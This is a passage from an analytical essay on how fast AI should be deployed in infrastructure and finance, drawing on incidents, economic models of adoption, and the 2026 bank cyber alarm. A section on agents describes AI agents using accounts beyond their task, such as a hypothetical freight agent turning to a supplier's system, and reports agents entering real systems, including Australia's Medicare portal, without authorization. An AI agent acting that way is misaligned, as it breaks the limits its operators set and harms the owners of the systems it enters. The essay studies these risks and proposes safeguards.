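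Corsaro gives no measurements of this loss. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) predicts that after a crisis, financial firms will return from AI to human strategies more slowly than they adopted AI, but this prediction comes from a theoretical model and still needs testing.

A cyberattack in 2025 showed what can happen when a food supply loses an automated system it depends on. United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main distributor for the American grocery chain Whole Foods, detected intruders on 5 June and shut down its entire network the next day. Food Trade News' *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI* (2025) reports that the shutdown affected more than 500 Whole Foods stores as well as independent grocers. Grantham-Philips photographed empty shelves in New York on 10 June for *Cyberattack on Whole Foods supplier that left store shelves bare* (2025). Some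 stores tracked deliveries with pen and paper, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

The manual fallback partly worked. UNFI (2025) announced on 13 June that it was shipping from the vast majority of its distribution centres, using manual workarounds where necessary. Online ordering returned on 16 June, but several retailers told Food Trade News that service did not fully recover until July. SecurityWeek's *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400M Sales Hit From June Cyberattack* reports that UNFI estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) reports that the company also cut its earnings outlook for the year.

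This was an attack on ordinary computer systems, and there is no sign that UNFI's staff had lost their skills. An AI ordering system could make a similar outage harder to handle. If software only transmits orders, a shop manager can phone them in when it fails. If AI has also been deciding how much milk each shop needs, the manager has to work out the quantity too, perhaps for the first time in years.

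### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent needs accounts and connections to do its work, and these may give it access to more than its task requires. Suppose a freight company tells an agent to clear a backlog of delayed shipments. If the approved method is blocked and the agent's account also gives it access to a supplier's system, the agent may use that system to finish the task. The company may have assumed that the task limited what the agent could do, when in practice only the account's permissions did.

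In several cases in 2026, AI agents entered real systems without authorization, including the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These cases show that agents can do this outside a simulation, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many agents had the opportunity and stayed within their limits. Entering a portal also doesn't show that an agent could interrupt the service behind it.

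The same weakness would be more dangerous in an agent that controls equipment. Lee reports that some early adopters are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms and for mining. Many British financial firms already have agents that act within predefined rules, and their safety depends largely on how the firms enforce those rules. A payment system that rejects sums above a spending limit works even if the agent ignores a written instruction to stay within it. In Fu and colleagues' simulation, the software likewise blocked withdrawals by depositors that had made a binding commitment.

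### Has AI already caused a major failure?

The largest disruptions described so far, at CrowdStrike and UNFI, were not AI failures. Two well-known market accidents, the flash crash of 2010 and the runaway orders at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, involved conventional trading software rather than AI. These cases don't show whether AI has caused a major blackout, food shortage or payment failure elsewhere.

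A list of confirmed AI failures might not show whether AI is safe. Lee writes that too many industrial operators can't work out what happened after an incident, because they monitor their office networks but not their operational technology. If a pump stops and nobody can tell whether an attacker, a worn part or a bad setting caused it, nobody can tell whether an AI system was at fault. Until more operators keep the necessary records, a low number of failures attributed to AI will be weak evidence that it is safe.

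### Savings and reliability forgone

Each year that an AI system is delayed, the equipment failures or waste it would have prevented still occur. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American infrastructure, lists safer transport, real-time supply chain analysis and faster detection of vulnerabilities among the benefits already visible.

Researchers have measured some possible gains from AI in finance experimentally. When Ross and colleagues' AI traders received ordinary news, every order they placed moved the price towards the true value. Without added news, the average pricing error in a market with only AI traders was between 1.33 and 2.10, for an asset worth between 90 and 120. Ross and colleagues compared these traders with random traders, which are easy to outperform. Hansen and Lee made a more demanding comparison, with finance professionals,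 and suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. If they are right, delaying that use would prolong markets' exposure to a human weakness that has contributed to past crises.

These are laboratory results, however, and they do not measure money saved or outages avoided. Most financial executives in the PwC survey reported no measurable return on their AI investments. A regulator given an estimate of the cost of delay can reasonably ask whether the figure comes from a live system and what that system replaced.

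The harm from delay also depends on which permission the regulator delays. A water company that cannot yet use a predictive maintenance model loses the model's warnings. If the company can use the model for warnings but not to shut down pumps automatically, it loses only the time an engineer takes to respond. That loss is small for most maintenance but large for tasks such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds.

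### Defenders and attackers

The case against waiting is strongest in cybersecurity, because attackers keep working while defenders delay. SC Media's *The deferral trap* summarises a paper by David Mussington, a former senior official at CISA, who argues that organisations compare the risks of AI with a present they wrongly assume is safe and stable. He points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that gained access to American infrastructure networks to prepare for possible sabotage. He also cites Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that can find and exploit serious vulnerabilities by itself and was behind the 2026 cyber alarm in banking. He argues that each month of delay widens the gap between what attackers can do and what defenders can handle.

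Lee also reports that one hacking group spent months mapping the control systems of American infrastructure, and that another attacked Poland's distributed energy systems in December 2025. These cases show that defenders are under pressure, but not that AI would help them keep up with attackers. The only measured improvement Lee gives comes from monitoring. Industrial organisations with comprehensive visibility of their operational technology contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Dragos sells that kind of monitoring, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

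Even if Mussington is right, his argument doesn't apply equally to every use of AI. A security team can use AI to search its logs and code for weaknesses without giving it any control over a turbine. Closed-loop control may help attackers. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that AI gives them more points of entry and new ways to manipulate a system. A regulator could therefore speed up the use of AI for defence while holding back AI that operates equipment.

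### Do institutions learn only by using AI?

Mussington also argues that waiting prevents organisations from learning how to govern AI. They need people who can evaluate its outputs, detect its failures and design useful oversight. He writes that this expertise "is built through use and iteration". Organisations that wait also leave others to write the standards.

The British survey suggests that using an AI system is not enough to understand it well, since only a minority of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had bought. Hospitals used the sepsis tool, but it took outside researchers to expose its weakness. Experience misled CrowdStrike, because each successful release gave the company more reason to trust a type of rule with a fault in its 21st field that had not yet surfaced.

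Some dangers are also invisible to any single user. A bank can study every trade its own model makes without discovering that its competitors' models are making the same ones. A regulator could find this out by comparing data from many banks, and researchers can test remedies in simulation, as Fu and colleagues did, without risking anyone's savings.

Other lessons can only be learned through use, such as how well an AI dispatcher suits a grid company's own power stations, weather and staff. But the company can learn this by letting the system only advise and keeping a record of how it does. Mussington's argument therefore supports starting early with limited uses, but gives little support for expanding an AI system's authority quickly. He himself would require human judgement before an AI system produces or acts on anything consequential.

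### Which dangers would a slower pace reduce?

Rushing deployment can make any of these failures more likely. Lee reports that pressure from boards and investors is leaving less time for testing and reducing scrutiny of new vendors. Some of the failures depend more on speed than others.

| Mechanism | What slower adoption changes | What depends on design |
|---|---|---|
| Common-mode failure | More time to examine suppliers | Number of suppliers, staged updates, fallbacks |
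| Similar models acting alike | Warning signs can appear while AI's share is small | Variety of models and information, rules for a crisis |
| Conditions outside the training data | Trials cover more seasons and faults | Safe behaviour in events that no trial included |
| Loss of skill | Experienced staff remain while the company tests its fallback | Regular practice without the AI |
| Agents exceeding their authority | More testing before agents gain access | Permissions and limits that the agent cannot change |

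Pacing helps most with loss of skill and with similar models acting alike. A company that replaces its dispatchers over ten years instead of one has more time to find out which skills it still needs before an emergency. In Ross and colleagues' misinformation test, pricing errors grew as AI's share of the market rose. If that share rises slowly, supervisors could spot the problem at 20% and stop the increase before 80%. The extra time doesn't help if they don't collect the data needed to spot it, and if the share still reaches 80%, the risk is the same as it would be after a fast rise.

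Common-mode failure and agents exceeding their authority depend more on design than on the pace of deployment. If every port rents the same scheduling model, a bad update will stop them all, whether they signed up in one year or over ten. An agent with access to the wrong system can misuse it on its first day. Pace matters more for failures in conditions outside the training data, because a longer trial includes more unusual days, though it may still miss the event that matters.

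Deploying a technology slowly does not by itself make it safe. Pendleton and colleagues recall that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet gradually in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

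## What does economic theory say about the right pace?

Waiting has value when a choice is hard to undo and better information is coming. Economists have used this idea to ask how fast a society should adopt AI. In their models, firms move too fast when other people bear part of the harm. The economists disagree about how society discovers the harm. Slow adoption is usually best if society can learn by waiting, but a large early rollout can be better if it learns only from use.

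### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a grid company thinks an AI dispatcher has a four-in-five chance of saving it $10 million and a one-in-five chance of costing it $30 million. If it installs the system now, it gains $2 million on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). Suppose also that trials elsewhere will reveal within a year which case it faces, and that waiting would reduce the savings to $9 million. If the company waits, it gains $7.2 million on average (0.8 × 9), because it never installs a bad system. Economists call the extra $5.2 million option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

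The company would have no reason to wait if it could detect and remove a bad system at a total cost of $1 million, including any harm the system caused. It would then gain $7.8 million by installing the dispatcher now. Waiting would also be pointless if the company would learn nothing new during the year.

### One sector after another

Later economic work on the pace of AI mostly builds on a model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. The two MIT economists imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will strike at some unknown date and cause yearly damage in every sector that is using the technology. Those sectors then return to the old technology if they can, but some are stuck. The model has these main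 quantities:

- δ is the yearly damage in a sector after a disaster, as a multiple of what the sector produces with the new technology.
- η is the probability that a sector using the technology cannot switch back.
- µ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous.
- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and *g*_O and *g*_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

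Each quiet year is mild evidence that no disaster is coming. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the speed at which µ falls:

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

A sector should switch when its extra yearly output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the yearly chance of a disaster (µλ), times the chance of being stuck (η), times everything a stuck sector would lose from then on. If sectors differ only in their damages, there is a threshold *L*. Sectors with damages below *L* should adopt, and the others should wait:

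(*L* − α) / (ρ − *g*_N) = (α − *r*) / (µλη) − *r* / (ρ − *g*_O)

Here α is how well the new technology suits a sector, and *r* is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. Acemoglu and Lensman set α to 1 in their example.

The example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average (λ = 0.05), and half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it (η = 0.5). Damages are spread evenly from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, reflecting the low end of a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey.

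After 30 years without a disaster, µ has fallen to 5.3% and *r* has fallen from 1 to 0.835. The first term on the right-hand side is then about 125 and the second is about 42. Multiplying their difference by ρ − *g*_N (0.014) gives 1.16, so *L* is 2.16. About 29% of sectors have damages below that level and should be using the technology.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
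|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |

With 2.6% growth, a sector whose damages would equal its output should adopt the new technology around year 18, and one whose damages would be five times its output around year 43. These dates illustrate the logic and aren't forecasts. They are late partly because of the danger and partly because the old and new technologies start out equally good in the model, so switching gains little for years. If the new technology started out 10% better, the first sector should adopt it around year 10.

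In the model's most surprising result (last column of the table), a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, except in the early years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damages grow with the technology's capability, so faster growth also means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, and a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

The journal version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), has the same threshold and growth rates but states the conclusions more carefully. Acemoglu and Lensman call the best adoption path "typically convex", meaning that adoption usually speeds up over time, and limit the surprising result to cases where damages are large. They also note that the results stay the same if each sector faces its own disaster instead of one that hits the whole economy.

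The right pace of adoption depends heavily on whether a technology's potential damage grows with its capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damages fixed in their *Online Appendix* (2024), they find that adoption should be much faster, and faster still for a technology that grows more quickly. They consider growing damages more realistic for AI. That seems right for cyberattacks, since a more capable model can find more weaknesses. But a blackout caused by an AI dispatcher does about the same damage however capable the AI is. For accidents of this kind, the damage probably depends more on how much of the grid the AI controls, so the case for delaying better models is weaker.

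### Why firms move too early

A firm weighs the same extra output from AI as society does, but against a smaller loss, because it ignores harm to others. A grid company that causes a blackout loses some sales and may pay a fine, but its customers lose production, food and heating.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count only the square root of the damage, so a firm whose sector would suffer damages of 4 acts as if they were 2. In their example with 2.6% growth, 92% of sectors would be using the technology by year 30, compared with the 29% that is best for society. The last sector would switch around year 31 instead of year 43.

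Firms can also adopt in the wrong order, with the more dangerous sector going first. Suppose a grid would suffer damages of 5 but its owner would bear only 1.2, while a parcel depot would suffer damages of 1.5 and its owner would bear 1.4. With the other figures as before, the depot should adopt around year 24 and the grid around year 43. If the decision were left to the owners, the grid company would adopt around year 21 and the depot's owner around year 23.

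### Taxes and a temporary bar

A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that the firm ignores. For using AI, the grid company would pay about 57% of the value of its output in year 20, falling to about 22% in year 40 as a disaster becomes less likely. To set these taxes, the government would have to know the damage in every sector and how much of it each firm would bear.

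A single tax rate for everyone needs less information but can't correct the order in which firms adopt, because the firm that would bear less damage itself switches first whatever the rate. A tax high enough to delay the grid company until year 43 would delay the depot even longer, although the depot should have adopted almost twenty years earlier.

A temporary bar can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. The government lets sectors with low damages choose freely and forbids the others to use the technology until a set date. In the example, it could bar the grid company until year 43 and leave the depot unrestricted. The depot would then adopt only about a year too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such bar always improves on no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage in every sector. They find that combining it with a single tax is generally better than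 using either alone. They call the bar a "regulatory sandbox", although it is stricter than the test schemes usually given that name.

A bar is attractive for infrastructure because it requires only a rough ranking of sectors by how harmful a failure would be. A regulator can see that a failure of grid control would be worse than one in a parcel depot without knowing whether the grid failure would cost four or six times the sector's output. But the proof shows only that a good bar exists, and one that is too long or covers the wrong sectors could do more harm than good.

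Some economists are less keen on restrictions set in advance. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that rules applied after the fact, especially liability for harm, work better in many situations. But liability depends on whether the firm can pay. If a blackout costs more than the grid company is worth, the most the company can lose in a lawsuit is its assets, so the threat of being sued doesn't reflect the full harm.

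### Harms that appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a technology's harms just as fast when nobody uses it as when everyone does. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this assumption "lab learning" and argues that the case for delay depends on it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans assumes instead that society discovers harms only through use.

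His model has two periods. Society chooses a level of adoption *x* between 0 and 1 for the first period and may change it in the second. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. With probability µ, AI is harmful, and each unit then also causes a larger damage *d*. If AI is harmful, society finds out by the end of the first period with probability *x*, so using an AI system at 30% of sites gives a 30% chance of discovering the harm. The discount factor β is the weight society gives to the second period.

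If *b* = 1, *d* = 4, β = 0.9 and µ = 0.2, the average gain from a unit of adoption in the first period is *b* − µ*d*, or 0.2. If society can reverse adoption, each unit also raises the chance of discovering a harm and avoiding it in the second period, which is worth βµ(*d* − *b*), or 0.54. In that case, each unit adds 0.74 in total, so society should adopt AI everywhere at once.

If adoption is irreversible, society can still use bad news, but only to stop further growth. The expected payoff is:

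(*x* + β)(*b* − µ*d*) + βµ(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)

The last part of the formula is the value of learning. It contains *x*, the chance of discovering a harm, times 1 − *x*, the share of the economy that has not yet adopted and can still be spared. With no adoption society learns nothing, and with full adoption it has nothing left to protect. The payoff is highest at:

*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − µ*d*) / (2βµ(*d* − *b*))

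With these numbers, that is about 69%. Society should hold back almost a third of its possible adoption and complete the rollout in the second period if no harm appears.

Learning from use can also justify adopting a technology whose expected harms seem to outweigh its expected benefits. Without learning, society should refuse AI in this example once the chance of harm exceeds 25%. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%, because the information gained is worth risking a single bad period. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 27%, the best level of adoption is still about 45%. The formulas printed in Gans's January 2024 draft would give 61% instead of 39% and 94% instead of 69%, apparently because of algebra errors, but his general conclusions still hold.

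| How society learns | If it can go back | If it cannot go back |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt sooner | Adopt less at first if AI looks good on balance, and possibly more if it looks bad |
| From tests and time | No change | Adopt less at first if AI looks good on balance, otherwise no change |

The entries compare the first period with a world in which society learns nothing.

Both kinds of learning occur in infrastructure. Gans thinks lab learning suits systems that behave the same way in tests as in the real world, as physical products often do. An engineer can simulate how a controller responds to a short circuit thousands of times without endangering anyone. Lab learning works less well where people react to the technology. A trial at one bank can't show how a market behaves once every bank has bought a similar model, and a short trial can't show what dispatchers will have forgotten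 after ten years of using the technology.

Reversibility is very valuable in both models. In Gans's example, the expected payoff is 0.92 if society can reverse adoption and 0.43 if it can't. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, if only a tenth of sectors would be stuck after a disaster instead of half, the first sector should adopt around year 6 instead of year 18, and the last around year 22 instead of year 43. An operator that wants to introduce AI sooner can therefore strengthen its case by paying for a tested manual fallback. Neither model explains how a sector becomes stuck, which is easier to learn from real cases of entrenchment and reversal.

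### A speed limit that adapts

A regulator may not know which kind of learning dominates, and firms usually know more about their technology than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a policy that works well without this knowledge. In their model, one firm chooses the scale of a technology in each period and can never reduce it. The technology is either good or bad. Information arrives as the firm expands and as time passes, and scale and time can interact, as when a side effect appears only after a system has run for years at a large scale.

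The firm is keener on expansion than society is, either because it ignores part of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how much keener, or what the firm has learned privately. It therefore looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over policies the minimum over firms of E[Σ β^(t−1) V(µ_t, ℓ_t)]

V is society's expected payoff in period *t*, ℓ_t is the technology's scale, and µ_t is the probability that the technology is good (the reverse of µ in the earlier models). E averages over possible outcomes, and Σ adds up the periods. The minimum covers every kind of private information and every degree of keenness the model allows.

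The answer is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows, and this plan sets a cap *c*_t for each period. The firm may not exceed the cap, and it pays nothing as long as ℓ_t ≤ *c*_t. The cap adapts because the plan responds to news. With Gans's numbers for the irreversible case, the cap would be 69% in the first period. In the second, it would rise to 100% if no harm had appeared and stay at 69% otherwise.

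The proof has two parts. First, no policy can guarantee more than the regulator's own plan would achieve, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, the cap never does worse than that plan. If the firm expands up to the cap, it follows the plan exactly. It might instead stay below the cap because it has had bad news or wants to wait for more news. Since the firm is keener to expand than society is, any reason that holds it back is at least as good a reason for society.

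A tax on each step of expansion offers no such guarantee. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that the worst case under such a tax can be arbitrarily bad. The paper describes "weak optimism", in which each period without a disaster leaves the firm just confident enough to continue, although society would want to stop on the same evidence. A hard limit on expansion prevents this. Below the limit, expansion is untaxed, so the firm is free to respond to what it learns.

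The 2026 paper also proves that the speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with this guarantee, provided the technology has a finite number of possible scales. Time-consistent means that the regulator never has a reason to replace the rest of the policy, whatever has happened so far. Other policies can match the guarantee at the start, for instance by rewarding the firm as it approaches the cap. But the regulator would later want to withdraw the reward, because the firm would be more willing to stop early without it. A firm that expects the rules to change may also alter its behaviour to influence them.

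A speed limit would also give researchers time to reduce the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if remedies can make a bad technology good, even if this is harder once the technology is widespread.

The "speed limit" theorem has a narrow scope. The cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, but it may not give the best result on average, and a regulator who knows the firms well might do better with another policy. The cap also applies to the total scale in each period, so a firm that has held back may catch up in a single jump. That jump could be dangerous for a grid company whose staff need years to learn a new way of working. The model also includes only one firm, so it does not address how to divide the cap among several firms that share a service.

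Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that AI needs such a limit today. They write that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Who would measure the scale?

These models describe adoption with a single number, or with a yes or no for each sector. In infrastructure, the effect of a limit would depend on what that number measures. A cap on how many grid companies use AI would, like the adoption surveys, count a chatbot the same as an AI dispatcher. It would also miss a company that starts letting its existing AI dispatcher act without approval, because the number of users would stay the same.

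A better measure for a grid might be the share of generating capacity under closed-loop AI control. This share rises when an AI system gains authority over generation, and adopting chatbots doesn't affect it. It wouldn't show whether companies depend on the same supplier, so a regulator would also need to know whose models they use. Few regulators could apply either measure soon, since even in finance most authorities don't yet collect data on AI adoption.

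Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator sees the scale exactly. In practice, the regulator would rely partly on reports from companies that want to expand, and a company close to its cap would have a reason to classify a system as advisory. The regulator could check these reports against the systems' actual permissions.

A limit on risk would be harder to check than a limit on how much AI is deployed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares rules for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. To check a rule on how they divide their computing power, an inspector has to classify what the computers are doing, while a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe requires outside assessors to estimate that risk. The same difference would apply at a port, where an inspector can count the cranes that AI operates but can only estimate the chance that they will all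 stop.

### Is silence good news about rare failures?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, twenty years without a disaster reduce the chance that the technology is dangerous from 20% to 8.4%. If the disaster took 200 years to arrive on average instead of 20, the same twenty years would reduce it only to 18%. Society would learn less from waiting, but rarity alone does not justify delay in this model. The last sector should adopt sooner, around year 27 instead of year 43, because the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, and the benefits are worth that smaller risk.

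A lack of observed disasters is misleading when the danger varies from year to year. The model assumes that the chance of discovering a disaster is the same whether 3% or 80% of sectors use the technology. But twenty years with no observed disaster at 3% would provide little evidence about common-mode failures or herding, which may appear only once most operators use similar systems. It would also provide little evidence about conditions that haven't occurred yet, or about failures that operators lack the records to recognise.

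A regulator could count only the evidence that bears on the danger. Before raising a cap, it could ask whether the systems had been through the relevant stress, at what level of adoption, and whether anyone would have detected a failure. Engineers similarly ask how much failure-free testing proves a system reliable. If the stress hasn't occurred naturally, the regulator can require a simulation or an exercise. Without such evidence, weak optimism can affect the regulator as well as the firm.

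### Rivals abroad

Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no foreign competitors. If customers leave a slow adopter and never come back, waiting is hard to undo too, so its option value shrinks. Gan treats competition between AI developers as a limit on how long safety measures can delay development. He uses an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so he allows a delay of at most twelve months at each stage.

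That deadline applies to the race to build advanced models, and infrastructure has no single equivalent. A household can't switch to a foreign power network if its own is slow to automate dispatch. Delay still raises the household's bills if AI would have saved fuel, but the network can adopt AI later without losing customers. Shipping lines can choose another port and traders another exchange, so it would be harder for ports and financial markets to wait while competitors adopt AI. An agreement on pace among neighbouring countries would therefore matter more for them than for a grid.

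Waiting can also be more valuable when other countries adopt first. If harms appear only once a system is in use, a country that holds back can learn from others' accidents without suffering them, provided those countries run similar systems and report what happened. But if every country waits for another to go first, none of them learns anything. A group of countries could instead agree to run limited trials in different services and share the results, so that each learns more than it would by taking the same risks alone.

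## Do crises speed up deployment or slow it down?

A crisis can speed up deployment or slow it down. Operators tend to adopt a technology faster when it looks likely to help end the emergency, and regulators tend to halt it when it looks like the cause. Studies of recessions and of the COVID-19 pandemic find that some firms adopted new technology sooner than planned, while others put off investments. The 2026 cyber alarm in banking led to faster repair of software flaws and more use of AI to find them, but there is little sign that banks gave AI more authority over payments or trades.

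### How an emergency gets a system installed

Suppose a food distributor has an AI system that suggests orders, and human planners decide what to buy. During a flu outbreak, a third of the planners are off sick in the same week that worried shoppers double their purchases. The remaining planners can't review every suggestion, so the manager lets the system place orders itself. The company's rules require a three-month trial first, but the board waives it and releases emergency money. The vendor has been trying to sell automatic ordering for a year and can switch it on the same day.

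The outbreak ends after six weeks. By then the company has signed a two-year contract and three planners have found other jobs. Nobody has decided that the system should keep its new authority, but taking it away would now mean hiring and training staff. A cyberattack can have the same effect if a security team can't keep up with its alerts and lets software disconnect machines without human approval.

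Crises also use up cash and managers' attention. A distributor that is struggling to pay its drivers may cancel the AI project altogether.

### The ratchet and the policy window

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, explained in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) how temporary measures outlast an emergency. In both world wars and the Great Depression, the US government took on new powers and gave up only some of them afterwards. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, which turns easily in one direction and resists turning back. For example, Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and they still do. Most wartime price controls and rationing, however, ended within a few years.

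Higgs wrote about governments, so applying his idea to companies is an analogy. But he also argued that spending figures miss much of a government's growth, because they don't show how many decisions it has authority over. Spending figures can miss growth in AI's authority in the same way, because a company can let a system act without approval while keeping its budget constant.

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy to explain how proposals get adopted. He found that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. A "policy window" opens when they come together, often after a crisis or an election. Advocates who have spent years on a proposal then present it as the answer to the new problem. The window soon closes, so officials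 usually choose from existing proposals.

In the distributor's case, the vendor's product was ready, but no one had completed a plan for limiting it. A regulator could also draft the conditions for emergency use before a crisis.

### What recessions did to routine work

Economists have tested whether downturns speed up automation, mostly with American data. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared tens of millions of online job adverts from 2007 with adverts from 2010 to 2015. Employers in the cities the 2008 recession hit hardest raised their requirements more than employers elsewhere. Their adverts became about 5 percentage points more likely to specify a level of education and also listed computer skills more often.

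Some of the increase in requirements could have happened without new technology, because employers can be choosier when many people are looking for work. Hershbein and Kahn argue that this can't explain all of it, because the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015, long after the recession. Cities and firms that raised their requirements more also invested more in capital. The effect was strongest in routine office work, such as clerical jobs, where software can replace some tasks. This evidence is indirect, since job adverts don't show what a company installed. Alicia Sasser Modestino and colleagues, in *Downskilling* (2016), found that employers relaxed some requirements as the labour market recovered, so part of the increase was temporary.

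In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, first circulated in 2012, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that essentially all of the decline in American routine jobs since the 1980s had happened in downturns. These jobs came back after earlier recessions, but not after those of 1991, 2001 and 2008. Companies may put off dismissing people while business is good, then reorganise when sales fall and they have to cut costs anyway.

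The pattern doesn't seem to hold in other rich countries. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2017) covers 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, did not recover their jobs more slowly than others after recent recessions. American law and management may therefore matter as much as the downturn. An American grid company that cuts its control-room staff in a recession might plausibly not restore those jobs afterwards, but this doesn't mean every utility would do the same.

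### What the pandemic changed

COVID-19 gave firms an additional reason to automate, because machines don't catch or spread the virus. *Pandemics and Automation* (2021), by Tahsin Saadi Sedik and Jiae Yoo at the International Monetary Fund, found that adoption of industrial robots sped up after earlier epidemics, especially where the epidemic was severe and came with a deep economic downturn.

Robot installations barely changed in the first year of COVID-19, then rose sharply. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 384,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2020, almost the same as in 2019, and about 517,000 in 2021. Factories that couldn't install equipment during lockdowns may have caught up later, but demand for electronics and other manufactured goods was also high, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the pandemic.

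Software spread sooner. Capucine Riom and Anna Valero surveyed 375 British businesses for *The Business Response to Covid-19* (2020). Over 60% said they had adopted new digital technologies or management practices between March and July 2020. Because the question covered video calls and remote working as well as more advanced systems, the survey is poor evidence about automation, though it is good evidence that firms can change their habits quickly.

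The average also combines firms that moved in opposite directions. In *Creative Disruption* (2022), Erling Barth, Alex Bryson and Harald Dale-Olsen combined a survey of Norwegian firms' technology investments with official records. The pandemic led some firms, generally the more productive ones, to introduce technology they hadn't planned to, and led others, generally less productive, to postpone projects. If infrastructure operators behave similarly, a crisis will widen the gap between a large port that can afford an AI scheduling system and a small one that can't.

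Online food shopping in Britain shows how much of a surge can last. According to the market research company Kantar, about 7% of grocery spending was online when the pandemic began. The share peaked at about 15% in February 2021 and was about 12% in 2023. The part of the increase that remained is:

(after − before) / (peak − before) = (12 − 7) / (15 − 7) ≈ 0.6

So roughly 60% of the increase lasted. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because online shopping was already on the rise. Retailers could respond quickly because they already had websites, vans and, in a few cases, automated warehouses.

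The same surge in demand disrupted some automated systems. Will Douglas Heaven reported in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (2020) that a supplier of sauces and condiments to Indian retailers had to repair its automated inventory system because bulk buying had broken the forecasts it used to reorder stock. A crisis can therefore increase the demand for automation while making models trained on normal conditions less reliable.

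### The 2026 cyber alarm in banking

The alarm began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* notes that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the first twelve companies, though four other large American banks were reportedly testing or examining the model too.

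That month, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the risks. By May the banks had a long list of repairs. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Mythos was finding between several hundred and several thousand weaknesses of low to moderate severity, and that it was good at combining minor flaws into a serious one. Banks were fixing some problems in days when they might previously have left them for weeks, and they expected to take systems offline more often for repairs.

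American regulators responded partly by easing other demands. Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 May, in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had postponed some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give the banks time to strengthen their systems. People familiar with the decision said examiners were still working with the banks and the delay didn't mean less oversight. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said he thought the bank had hundreds of people working on the problem full time.

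Three European warnings appeared on 7 July. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) describes how AI gives defenders less time. Software makers usually have about 90 days to fix a flaw before whoever found it makes it public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but AI can now do it in minutes or hours. The ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) adds that the board raised its rating of the risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June.

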